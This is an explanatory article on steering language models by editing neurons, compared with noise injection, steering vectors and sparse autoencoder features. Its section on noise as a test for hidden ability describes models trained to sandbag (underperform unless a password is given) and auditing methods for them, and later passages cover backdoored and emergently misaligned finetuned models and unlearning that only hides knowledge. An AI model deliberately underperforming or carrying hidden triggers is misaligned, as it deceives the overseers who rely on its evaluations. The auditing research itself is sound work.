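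Normalisation affects how far an edit to a neuron can shift the residual stream. In the Gemma models that Liu tested, which rescale each MLP layer's output, raising a neuron's activation never brought the stream's alignment with the neuron's output vector above 0.19. Even the easiest switches that Liu found in other models needed a higher alignment than that.

Gemma's text also collapses at unusually low doses. Liu attributes this to a single dimension that carries almost all the length of its residual stream. If the stream has a length of 50 and one dimension accounts for 49.9 of it, the remaining dimensions, which the model uses for most of its computation, have a combined length of only about 3.2. At Gemma's collapse dose of 0.31, a push has a length of 15.5, nearly five times the combined length of those remaining dimensions.

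The safe range also differs between models without this problem. In tests on 24 random neurons per model, the average collapse dose was 1.37 for Qwen3-4B, 1.65 for Qwen3.5-4B and 1.79 for Mistral-7B. So two models of the same size from the same developer can need different limits.

The code also has to intervene in the right place. Chawla and Dhiman changed the activation just before the down projection. Software that merges the steps of the MLP to save time may not compute that activation separately, so whoever is editing the model has to turn the merging off or add the neuron's output vector to the residual stream instead. Layer numbering can also cause mistakes. Chawla and Dhiman count from zero, so their layer 9 is the tenth layer, and someone who counts from one would edit an unrelated neuron without getting an error message.

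Breen ran into several of these differences when adapting the *Neuron Persona Library* from Qwen to Talkie. Talkie multiplies the output of each MLP by a learned gain, so the output vectors had to include that gain. The chat format and the baseline also differed. Historical people and professions are normal replies for Talkie, which was trained on text from before 1931, so a count of personas that suggests an effect in Qwen may not indicate one in Talkie.

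### Changes to the same model

Less work is needed when the weights come from the same training run. Quantization can change a neuron's effect, but it doesn't reorder the neurons, so neuron 7515 is still the same neuron. An editor who quantizes a model can probably use the same neuron but should repeat the dose sweep and the final comparison.

Further training also keeps the neurons in the same order, so a neuron's number still identifies the same neuron, although its function may have changed. Shone and Dunlap relied on this ordering when they compared finetuned models with their originals. Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next point they measured, 100,000 training steps later. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while neurons in layers 3 to 5 were less stable. These figures cover only neurons that already had a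 match in another model, and others may be less stable. Finetuning is usually much shorter than 100,000 steps, but it may target the behaviour that the edit controls.

A new tokenizer can do more damage because it changes the neurons' input. Many of the universal neurons in GPT-2 fire on one particular token. A common word can have four tokens in GPT-2, depending on capitalization and whether a space comes before it, and some neurons respond to only some of them. If a new tokenizer splits the word in two, the token that activated the neuron no longer exists. The model also needs more training to use the new tokens, which may also change the neuron.

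Saha and colleagues developed Neural FOXP2, a method for changing a model's default language. It edits autoencoder features instead of single neurons, and they trained a separate autoencoder for each layer of LLaMA-3 8B. A different model would need new autoencoders before the search for features to edit could begin.

Saha and colleagues' measure of success depends on the tokenizer. For each of the first three tokens of a reply, they add up the probabilities of all Hindi tokens and subtract those of all English tokens. A new tokenizer changes the lists of Hindi and English tokens. Even with the original tokenizer, names, numbers, borrowed words and Hindi in Latin letters are hard to assign to a list, so they recommend trying several versions of the lists.

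The edit also has to happen in a particular band of layers. The measure was −0.55 without an edit, a strong preference for English. The full edit raised it to 0.30, but an edit outside the band raised it only to −0.34, so picking the wrong layers would lose about three quarters of the gain.

Saha and colleagues expect an edit to be reusable only within the same family of checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights). They want it validated again before anyone transfers it to another model with the same architecture, and they warn that further training can invalidate it. These expectations are sensible, but the researchers reported results for only one model and did not measure such failures.

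### How much of the search can be automated

Automation has made the early stages much faster. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most automated methods have a larger language model write each neuron's description from the passages that activate it most. Choi, Huang and colleagues published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the descriptions cheaply, and on automatic tests these were about as good as a human expert's. Goodfire's agents also test the descriptions they write.

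Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring the insides of language models, announced in November 2026 that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its users. Even if each explanation covers a different one of these neurons, about 85% have none. Someone working on one of the nine models can now look up in seconds what activates a candidate neuron, but someone working on another model has to produce this data first. The J-lens also has to be fitted to each model, as Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* explains.

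These descriptions shorten the search for candidate neurons but don't replace the causal tests. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used automatic descriptions to study how a model handles ethical questions, but doesn't treat them as evidence that a neuron performs moral reasoning.

Scoring neurons with forward passes alone takes less compute and sometimes finds neurons that gradients miss. Liu compared activations on contrasting prompts and steered the candidate neurons. One neuron switched Qwen3-4B from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts, though it ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient. Such neurons have little effect until they are steered strongly. Liu tested only a simple gradient, so integrated gradients might do better.

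The dose sweep gets shorter too. Once an editor has measured the collapse dose for a few random neurons, the lengths of the output vectors and of the residual stream give a rough upper limit on the dose for other neurons. This prediction was very good in Gemma 3 but much less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The editor still has to generate replies to find the dose at which the behaviour changes, because the prediction gives only the upper end of the range.

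AI agents can write contrasts, run the edits and rate the output. Breen built the Talkie collection with AI coding agents and used language models to judge the replies, but no independent human reviewers have validated the labels. The judge can also be hard to reproduce. Breen didn't have the exact instructions behind the ratings in the *Neuron Persona Library* and used a different judge model with a new rubric, so the two projects' scores aren't directly comparable.

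If a model rates the replies, the editor in the example above could read just 100 of the 1,594, without knowing which edit produced each one, and check whether their own ratings agree with the model's. That takes about half an hour instead of nine hours. The editor still has to decide what counts as the behaviour, look for accidental differences between the contrasting texts, and choose controls and side-effect tests that suit the model's intended use. An agent can propose all of these, but if it gets the contrast wrong, the faster search will still find the wrong neuron.

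When the editor moves to another model, they can usually reuse the written pairs, test messages and rating instructions. The 40 scoring passes take seconds to repeat. A matched neuron from the first model could shorten the list of 20 candidates, but the editor still has to rerun the dose sweep and the comparison with random neurons in full.

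## Comparison with noise and other untargeted perturbations

In an untargeted perturbation, the researcher changes the network without searching for neurons tied to a particular feature, then measures the effect on the output. Random-neuron controls are one use. Researchers also use untargeted perturbations on their own to find out how much disturbance a network tolerates or whether a model could do better than its test scores suggest.

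### Four kinds of untargeted change

Gaussian noise adds a random number to every weight or every activation. The numbers come from a bell curve with a mean of zero, and the curve's standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the noise.

Dropout sets a random share p of the activations to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps their expected total the same. With p = 0.1, the surviving activations grow by 11%. Researchers normally use dropout during training, but they can also apply it when testing a trained model. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* notes that many recent language models were trained without dropout, so they have never adapted to it.

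Random ablation sets randomly chosen neurons to zero, as dropout does, but it doesn't scale up the remaining neurons to compensate. It therefore shrinks the layer's output on average.

Coarse quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. With 4 bits there are 16 values, and if they are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. The rounding errors look random, but rounding the same weights again gives the same errors, so each rounding scheme produces only one altered network. With Gaussian noise, a researcher can draw a thousand samples and compare the results.

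None of these methods requires knowing what any neuron does or having texts with and without a feature. The researcher needs access to the weights or activations and must know roughly how large they usually are, because noise with σ = 0.01 is slight for weights around 1 but overwhelming for weights around 0.001.

### Why noise mostly cancels out

Suppose m measures a behaviour and someone changes one neuron's activation. For a small change, the effect on m is approximately:

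change in m ≈ slope × push + ½ × curvature × push²

The first term is the first-order effect, which a targeted edit relies on. Its sign depends on the sign of the push. The second term is the same for a push up and a push down, because squaring removes the sign. For example, let m = 4a − a², with the activation a at 1. The slope there is 2 and the curvature is −2:

| Size of the push | Effect of pushing up | Effect of pushing down | Average |
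|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.75 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | +0.44 | −0.56 | −0.06 |

Someone making a targeted edit chooses the direction. Noise goes up or down at random, so its average effect is in the last column. Halving the push roughly halves the effect of a targeted edit, but cuts the average effect of noise to a quarter. With independent noise on many activations or weights, the slopes cancel in the same way:

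average change in m ≈ ½ × σ² × (sum of the curvatures)

Whether noise helps or harms on average therefore depends on the curvature of the model's score. Small changes in any direction lower the score if it is at a peak and raise it if it is in a dip. Training usually leaves a model near a peak on the tasks it was trained for, so noise tends to make it worse.

The cancellation applies only to averages. A single draw of noise still has a first-order effect, with a random sign and a typical size of σ times the length of the gradient (the list of all the slopes). Someone who tries thousands of draws and keeps the best is therefore using the slopes, but inefficiently. The best of 5,000 draws should have a first-order effect about 3.7 times the typical size, while with 4,096 activations, a push along the gradient of the same length as the noise would have 64 times the typical effect.

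### A random direction barely touches any one feature

The figure of 64 assumes a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. For a random direction of length 1, the squares of its components along 4,096 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096. Its typical component along any given feature is the square root of that, or 1/64.

In the earlier example, with a dose of 0.3 and a push of length 15, a random push moves only about 0.23 along the chosen feature. To move as far along it as a targeted push, a random push would need a dose of about 19, more than ten times the dose at which Liu's Qwen and Llama models collapsed. Trying more random directions hardly helps, since the chance that one has even a tenth of its length along the feature is about one in six billion. Nearly all of the push goes in other directions, where it can disturb other things.

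Random neurons are more likely to have an effect than random directions because training has shaped their output vectors. This may partly explain why Chawla and Dhiman's random neurons noticeably affected the character's mood.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, on 18 language models and 17 tasks. They also learned one fixed vector per layer that improved the same task. The average shift caused by a trained adapter had a cosine of 0.64 with the learned vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The shift caused by an adapter with random weights had a cosine of 0.06. This is higher than 1/64, perhaps because real activations are not spread evenly over the dimensions.

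The random adapters also moved different inputs in much the same direction. On average, the change to each input had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the adapter's mean change, compared with 0.91 for trained adapters. A random change to the weights can therefore act much like adding one random steering vector to every input.

### Noise as a test for hidden ability

The best-known use of noise on language models is to look for sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2025, first released in 2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of models made to underperform. Some of these models then scored higher, while ordinary models tended to get worse.

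The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already doing its best. The second is that noise sometimes disrupts whatever makes a model underperform before it destroys the underlying ability. In terms of curvature, a sandbagging model's score is in a dip. Tice and colleagues summarised the result as an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = highest accuracy at any noise level ÷ accuracy without noise

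A model that rises from 30% to 45% at its best noise level has a ratio of 1.5.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested the method on harder cases. One team trained two versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, called Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify them among ordinary models. The researchers ran the noise tests after the game, when they already knew which models had been trained to underperform.

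The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but small compared with the variation between tasks (standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076). If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, their AUROC for detecting sandbagged tasks is only about 0.66, which is far too low to justify accusing a model of hiding something.

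The same researchers saw ratios of about 2 when they only prompted a model to do badly. Noise apparently disrupts such an instruction much more easily than it disrupts trained underperformance. Cedar is a particularly difficult case because it was trained to imitate the outputs of a weaker model.

The ratio is also biased upward because it uses the highest of several scores. Suppose noise changes which questions a model gets right but leaves its true accuracy at 50%. On a test of 100 questions, each score varies by about 5 points through luck, so the best of five noise levels averages about 56%. The ratio would then be about 1.12 even if the model had no hidden ability. Using more questions and more draws of noise reduces this bias but requires more computation, especially on long tasks.

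Training the models on a single worked solution revealed much more. It raised Oak's score on a set of hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points. Giving Oak the password raised the score by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than remove the sandbagging. Some ordinary models also gained 10 points on other tests from such training, so it is better for bringing out ability than for proving that a model was hiding it.

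The forum post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* uses noise for a similar purpose, with mixed results. Adding noise was "surprisingly ineffective" in an experiment that combined it with repeated finetuning on selected answers. According to the post, noise is still useful when someone can check the answers, because most of them can be wrong as long as the correct ones are easy to recognise. A commenter on the post speculates that quantization would also make models more truthful by disrupting complex behaviour such as deception.

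### Ordinary models can improve too

The first assumption behind the sandbagging test has not held up well. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of noisy copies that beat the original on a task increased with model size, and on some tasks most copies did better. Noise also helped the base version of OLMo3-7B, whose training data and methods are public, so the researchers could rule out intentional sandbagging.

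Gan and Isola turned this into a method called RandOpt. It creates up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores them on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50, and has those vote on each new question. The method was about as accurate as standard training methods that used the same computation.

Part of the gain has little to do with reasoning. On a set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 86.7% with RandOpt. Of that score, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. A more lenient marking program would have recovered the 19.0 points without noise. The best copies for one task also tended to do worse on others, so an improvement found by noise should be checked for side effects, as a neuron edit should.

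Gan and Isola conclude that many specialists lie close to the weights of a large trained model. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but gave a simpler explanation. They left the whole network unchanged and added a fixed random number to the score of each word in the vocabulary, which makes the model slightly prefer some words over others. They then selected 50 of these variants and had them vote. These are some of their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, as percentages of correct answers:

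| Method | Countdown (number puzzles) | School maths | MATH-500 (harder maths) | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 66.6 | 87.5 | 63.3 | 38.0 |
| Averaged weights of noisy copies | 68.4 | 87.6 | 62.0 | 36.5 |
| Noise on weights, then voting | 91.7 | 89.8 | 80.7 | 48.3 |
| Noise on word scores, then voting | 90.7 | 91.9 | 81.3 | 52.5 |
| Ordinary random sampling, then voting | 92.1 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 49.8 |

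The last row uses repeated answers from the original model, with no noise added to the network and no selection. It does about as well as adding noise to the weights, so most of the gain on these tasks must come from varied answers and voting on them. For weaker models, selecting good variants still mattered.

Averaging the weights of the selected copies removed almost all of their benefit on these tasks, which also suggests that they did not succeed by all moving in a helpful direction. Averaging 50 independent draws of noise shrinks the noise to about a seventh of its length but preserves anything the draws have in common. If the copies had shared a helpful direction, their average should have kept much of the benefit.

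Dufour and colleagues also added noise to one layer at a time. On Countdown, noise in any layer they tried improved performance substantially. Within the first layer, noise on any single component recovered at least 85% of the full gain. An improvement from adding noise to layer 9, for example, is therefore very weak evidence that layer 9 contains the relevant ability. Ablation gives better evidence of where an ability is located, although redundancy and self-repair complicate its results.

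The sandbagging test still has some use after these two studies, because a large rise in score from a single noisy copy, without voting or selection, is a reason to investigate a model. But the rise could mean that the model was sandbagging, that it normally uses the wrong answer format, or that the researcher tried enough noise samples to find one that raised the score by chance.

### Both kinds of change in one network

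The difference between targeted and untargeted changes is easier to see when a study applies both to the same network. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui et al., 2026) describes a simulated rat whose limbs follow a rhythm from a small network modelled on the spinal cord. Each unit stands for a known type of nerve cell. V0 cells keep the limbs alternating, as in a trot, while V3 cells synchronise left and right, as in a bound.

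The researchers multiplied the network's weights by random factors with a standard deviation of 0.5, keeping their signs, and the rat still mostly trotted. When they instead silenced the two types of V0 cell, the rat switched to bounding, as mice without these cells do. Silencing the V3 cells left the trot intact, so the switch does not result from losing just any group of cells.

Adding noise showed that the trot survives large errors in the connection strengths, which matters because biologists cannot measure these strengths exactly. Ablating V0 cells could not have shown this, but it revealed that the cells are essential for trotting, which the noise did not. The results don't establish that the ablation was the stronger change, because there is no common scale for comparing random changes to all the weights with the loss of a whole cell type.

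The effect of the targeted edit also depended on its strength. The trot persisted until V0 activity fell to about 35% of normal, and bounding had replaced it by the time activity reached about 10%. Someone who only halved the activity would have wrongly concluded that these cells were unimportant.

A small untargeted change can also do more damage than a large targeted one. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to move along a virtual track and stop in a reward zone. On half of the trials nothing marked the zone, so the network had to track its position from its speed. They switched off neurons to measure how far each one moved the most likely stopping place. Multiplying the output of under 2% of the neurons, chosen by this measure, by factors such as 0.3 and 2.25 then shifted the stopping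 place predictably.

Multiplying all the recurrent weights by 1.1 cut the reward rate to 12.8% and drove the network's activity far outside its normal range. Errors accumulate in a recurrent network because each step starts from the result of the last. A signal that should stay constant but grows by 10% per step is 6.7 times its correct size after 20 steps. Scaling also pushes every weight away from zero, so its effects don't cancel as those of zero-mean noise can. The percentage by which the weights change is therefore a poor guide to how disruptive an untargeted change will be.

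Networks that do modular addition show what kind of mistake each method produces. In modular addition the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 7 + 12 = 4 when the cycle has 15 numbers. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that most neurons in the first layer follow a simple wave, and that the network combines groups of neurons with different frequencies. They model the score of a possible answer k, when the right answer is c and there are n numbers, as a sum over the frequencies f:

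score of k = sum of cos(2πf(k − c)/n)

Take n = 15 and two groups of neurons, with frequencies 3 and 5. The right answer and its main rivals then have these scores:

| Answer | Both groups | Frequency-3 group ablated | Frequency-5 group ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong by 3 | 0.19 | 1 | −0.81 |
| Wrong by 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong by 6 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.31 |

Ablating the frequency-3 group creates a five-way tie between answers that differ by multiples of 3. The network can still work out the remainder after division by 3, but not after division by 5. Ablating the other group does the reverse, so one can tell from the pattern of mistakes what each group contributed.

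Small random errors in the scores would not change the answer, because the correct answer scores 0.69 higher than any other. Larger errors would mostly produce answers that are off by 6, since those have the next-highest scores. Adding noise therefore shows how large the margin is and which mistakes are closest, but not how the computation is divided among the network's parts.

McCracken and colleagues also replaced the neurons in simple multilayer networks with waves fitted to them, and the networks still answered every test question correctly. This is good evidence for their description of the neurons, but adding noise would be a useful control. If the networks also tolerated random errors as large as the differences between the waves and the real neurons, the result would show that the description is close enough, but not that the small details it leaves out are meaningless.

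### Choosing between noise and a targeted edit

| | Targeted neuron edit | Noise and other untargeted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Usually examples with and without the feature | None to make the change, but a scored test to judge it |
| Access | Activations or weights of particular neurons | Weights or activations as a whole |
| Effort | Mostly human: writing contrasts, designing controls, reading replies | Mostly computing: many draws at several strengths |
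| Transfer between architectures | The search and the dose sweep start again | The procedure carries over, but its strength needs new tuning |
| Direction of effect | The editor chooses it | Random for each draw; curvature sets the average for zero-mean noise |
| Side effects | Concentrated on whatever else the neurons do | Spread over everything the network does |
| What a result proves | Changing these neurons by this amount changes this behaviour | The network tolerates this disturbance, or an altered version scores differently |

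Noise transfers easily because it is applied to all neurons in the same way, so their order doesn't matter. The scale of the weights still matters, because the same amount of noise changes large weights proportionally less than small ones. Multiplying each weight by a random factor, as in the rat study, avoids this problem.

Testing random noise can take a lot of computation, even though nobody has to write examples. Testing six noise levels with ten draws each on 500 questions takes 30,000 answers. Scoring 5,000 noisy copies on 200 examples, a typical setting for RandOpt, takes a million. Marking this many answers is practical when a program can do it, but not when a person has to judge whether a character sounds guarded.

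Noise is the better first step when the question is about the whole network and no one has a feature in mind yet. For example, someone about to quantize a model could add noise about as large as the rounding errors and see which abilities suffer first. An auditor who suspects that a model is underperforming could try noise before searching for responsible neurons, if the test's answers can be checked. If a correct solution is available, the results for Cedar and Oak suggest also training the model on it.

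Noise can also help researchers choose test prompts before they edit neurons. If slight noise changes a model's answers to the prompts, they are probably too sensitive to distinguish a specific effect from a general disturbance, and the researchers can look for prompts with more stable answers. A single overall score is not enough for this check, as the dispute over selective units showed.

Only a targeted edit can show what particular neurons do or reliably push a behaviour in a chosen direction. Suppose a researcher wants a model to stop answering in French. Strong enough noise would achieve this, but the model would probably lose its ability to answer in English too. Selecting among thousands of noisy copies might produce one that avoids French, but the researcher would still not know which of its billions of changed weights mattered, or how to weaken the effect slightly. With an edit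 to a few neurons, the researcher can weaken the edit, reverse it, or restore the neurons one at a time to see which ones the effect depends on.

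## Comparison with steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features

Instead of editing individual neurons, an editor can make a targeted change with a steering vector computed from examples of the target behaviour, or with a feature from a separately trained sparse autoencoder. Both alternatives add a vector to the residual stream, as steering a neuron does, so the methods differ mainly in where the vector comes from.

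### Computing a steering vector

The simplest method is the difference in means. The editor runs the model on examples with and without the behaviour, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

steering vector = mean with the behaviour − mean without it

As the model generates text, the editor adds a multiple of this vector to the stream at the same layer. Suppose the stream has only two numbers and averages (5, 2) on French text and (1, 1) on English text. The steering vector is the difference, (4, 1), and at a strength of 0.5 the editor adds (2, 0.5). This vector combines everything that differs between the two sets of text. If the second number tracks formality and the French examples happened to be more formal, the edit also makes the text more formal. With a ranking of neurons, an editor can sometimes spot the neuron for formality and leave it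 out.

Closely matched examples reduce this problem. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran models twice on each of 1,014 questions, with and without an added instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". Nothing else differed, so the steering vector should mostly reflect the instruction. The paper then tested whether adding the vector made the models follow the instruction on new questions that didn't contain it.

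An editor can also choose the direction by training a classifier to separate the two sets of activations and using its weights as the vector, or by using gradient descent to find the vector that most increases the probability of the wanted replies. Only the last method optimises the effect on the output. A direction that separates two sets of activations well can still be useless for steering. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) in 16 models. Steering along the direction of a classifier designed to detect such behaviour worked no better than steering in random directions.

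### Training and pushing a sparse autoencoder feature

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require examples of any particular behaviour. The researcher records activations on a large amount of text and trains the autoencoder to rebuild each activation x from a few features. In a standard design, each feature has input weights e, a bias b and an output vector d:

f = max(0, e · x + b)

rebuilt x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

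Training a sparse autoencoder minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Each feature is in effect an extra ReLU neuron trained to be rarely active. Steering with a feature means adding a multiple of its output vector d to the residual stream.

In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represented three features with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so no edit to one neuron could affect only one feature. An autoencoder with three features can use these patterns as both input weights and output vectors. When only the second feature is present, the autoencoder's three weighted sums are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so only its second feature is active. Removing the first feature's contribution does not change the other two.

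Even here, pushing disturbs other features more than removing does. If the editor adds (1, 0) while the second feature is present, the activations become (0.5, 0.87), and the autoencoder gives both features an activation of 0.5. The push has therefore added the first feature at half strength and halved the second. Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, so any two features usually overlap much less, but a strong push can still interfere with many features.

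In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the model talk about the bridge (Anthropic, *Evaluating feature steering*, 2024). Choosing a feature by what activates it doesn't always work as well. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that the inputs that activate a feature do not fully describe its effect, and that steering works if the editor selects the right features. The "John" neuron poses the same problem, since its description doesn't mention the word it promotes.

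A sparse autoencoder may also lack the wanted feature. The forum post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. A model's neurons at least don't depend on the random seed of a second training run.

### A neuron push as a special case

The output of an MLP layer is a sum of activations times output vectors. If the editor raises the activation of neuron k by a constant c at every position, only one term changes:

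a₁v₁ + … + (aₖ + c)vₖ + … + aₙvₙ = original output + c × vₖ

This is the same as adding a steering vector vₖ at strength c, unless the model rescales the layer's output afterwards, as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do. But the editor can't choose the vector's direction, because training has already fixed it.

How much this restricts the editor depends on how many neurons they steer. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Because a layer has three times as many output vectors as the stream has dimensions, some combination of its neurons can almost certainly reproduce any steering vector exactly, but that may take 4,096 neurons. If the output vectors pointed in random directions, the single neuron closest to a given steering vector would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with it. Steering with one neuron therefore works only if training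 has produced a neuron that writes close to the direction the editor wants.

Unlike an ordinary steering vector, a neuron also has a condition for when to act. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because its activation determines where in the text the model adds the vector and how strongly. Adding a constant to the activation bypasses this gate. Multiplying the activation, as CANS does, or editing it only within a range, as NeuronLens does, keeps the edit dependent on context.

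### Neurons against trained tools

If a model already contains hundreds of thousands of such vectors, an editor may not need to train new ones. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap chose without labels steered models about as well as trained methods, though they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. This gap makes sense because steering needs only one direction that produces the behaviour, and the editor can adjust its strength. A detector has to recognise harmful text in all its forms, which probably activate different neurons, and a trained classifier can learn how much weight to give each neuron.

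Shone and Dunlap audited models that researchers had deliberately finetuned to have hidden problems. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. By comparing these models with the originals, they found neurons behind the trained behaviour and built methods for finding that behaviour from the weights. They conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. If so, descriptions of the original model's neurons should still be useful to someone auditing the finetuned model.

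They also examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Ablating neurons to remove a fact could also just hide it, and a lower test score would not show which had happened.

### Choosing a small set by optimisation

Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what they appear to do. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) used an optimisation procedure to choose them instead. Their "neurons" are individual output values of attention heads, recorded at the last token of the prompt, so "units" is a better word here. Like an MLP neuron, each unit multiplies a fixed vector that the model adds to the residual stream, so changing its value works in much the same way.

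The method, DSI, starts from two kinds of prompt. One gives a bare word, such as "loved", and the other first gives ten solved examples, such as English words with their French translations. DSI then proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates each unit's average change in activation between the two kinds of prompt.
2. It multiplies this change by a gradient, modified to be more stable, to estimate how much the change would raise the score of the right answer.
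3. It takes the units with the highest estimates, up to a fixed number, and repeatedly adjusts both the choice of units and the strength of each push to make the right answers more likely.
4. It adds the resulting pushes to the model's activations on prompts without examples.

The third step matters because pushes in different layers interact. Suppose a model multiplies two signals, both equal to 3, for a product of 9. Raising an early unit by 1 raises both signals to 4 and the product to 16, a rise of 7. Raising a later unit by 1 raises only the first signal, so the product is 4 × 3 = 12, a rise of 3. Both pushes together give 5 × 4 = 20, a rise of 11 rather than 10. The estimates in step 2 miss the extra 1 because they treat each push separately. They can also have the wrong sign. Some of the 16 units with the highest estimates for translating into French lowered the right answer's score.

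Ernst and colleagues tested 12 tasks. In six, the model had to produce an answer that wasn't in the prompt, such as a country's capital. In the other six it had to pick one from the prompt, such as the only fruit in a list. The main baseline was the function vector, which averages the outputs of the attention heads that matter most across several tasks and adds the result at one layer. These are the average accuracies for two of the three models:

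| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B, produce | Qwen3-8B, produce | Llama 3.2 3B, pick | Qwen3-8B, pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 28% | 3% |
| Function vector, best layer for each task | 57% | 33% | 63% | 43% |
| 64 units, no repeated adjustment | 66% | 53% | 73% | 65% |
| 64 units, full method | 89% | 87% | 98% | 98% |
| 3,072 or 4,096 units, full method | 90% | 89% | 99% | 99% |

The 64 units make up less than 0.1% of the attention-head units in either model, and adding thousands more hardly helped. On many tasks, 4 to 32 units were enough. Spreading the units over several layers helped most when the set was small, and sets of 64 or more could also work when all the units came from a single layer.

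This is strong evidence that a small set of units can trigger a task, but weaker evidence that sparse edits beat steering vectors, because DSI fitted its pushes to the right answers for each task and the function vectors had no such training. The advantage is smaller in the third row, which is a fairer comparison because it uses one strength for all the units. The tests also scored only the first token of each answer, and getting a model to translate one word is much easier than keeping a long reply in character.

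### Benchmarks with prompting as a baseline

An editor can also ask the model for the behaviour in a prompt. *AxBench* (2025), a large benchmark on Gemma-2 2B and 9B, compares steering methods with prompting and finetuning. Prompting steered best, followed by finetuning and then all the methods that change activations. Methods that read the activations, including the difference in means, were best at detecting concepts.

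A language model gives each reply a score from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a reply that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the question gets 0. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5.

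Ernst and colleagues also ran DSI on this benchmark, with 500 concepts per model. DSI did about as well as recent trained vectors when it steered as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, and still did so with 1,024 units. With 64 units, it matched older steering methods. DSI's large advantage over function vectors therefore did not extend to trained vectors on open-ended writing.

Many of the units chosen to steer a concept were also not specific to it. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts that they could steer well in the 9B model, each with a set of 256 units. Each of 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so together they made up at least a quarter of the average set. These shared units may help insert any concept into a reply. Someone who looked at only one set could easily mistake them for units that represent its concept.

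*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at side effects. It compared 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of the same two Gemma models, using eleven measures of damage, including tests of knowledge, maths, bias and truthfulness. No method that changes activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage on average.

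The results below are for the 2B model on English prompts. LoRA is a form of finetuning. A-PSR learns a steering vector for each layer and a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token. RePS trains a vector on preferred and rejected replies. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Rise in concept score | Fall in relevance | Fall in fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
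|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Prompting wasn't best on every measure, since A-PSR did the most to make the model express a concept. Yang and colleagues tried a million ways of weighting the eleven measures of damage. When they drew the weights evenly, prompting was undominated in more than 99.8% of cases, meaning that no other method had both a stronger effect and less damage. But a method can be undominated just because it is mild. Someone who needs a very strong effect, or wants to adjust it gradually, still has a reason to steer.

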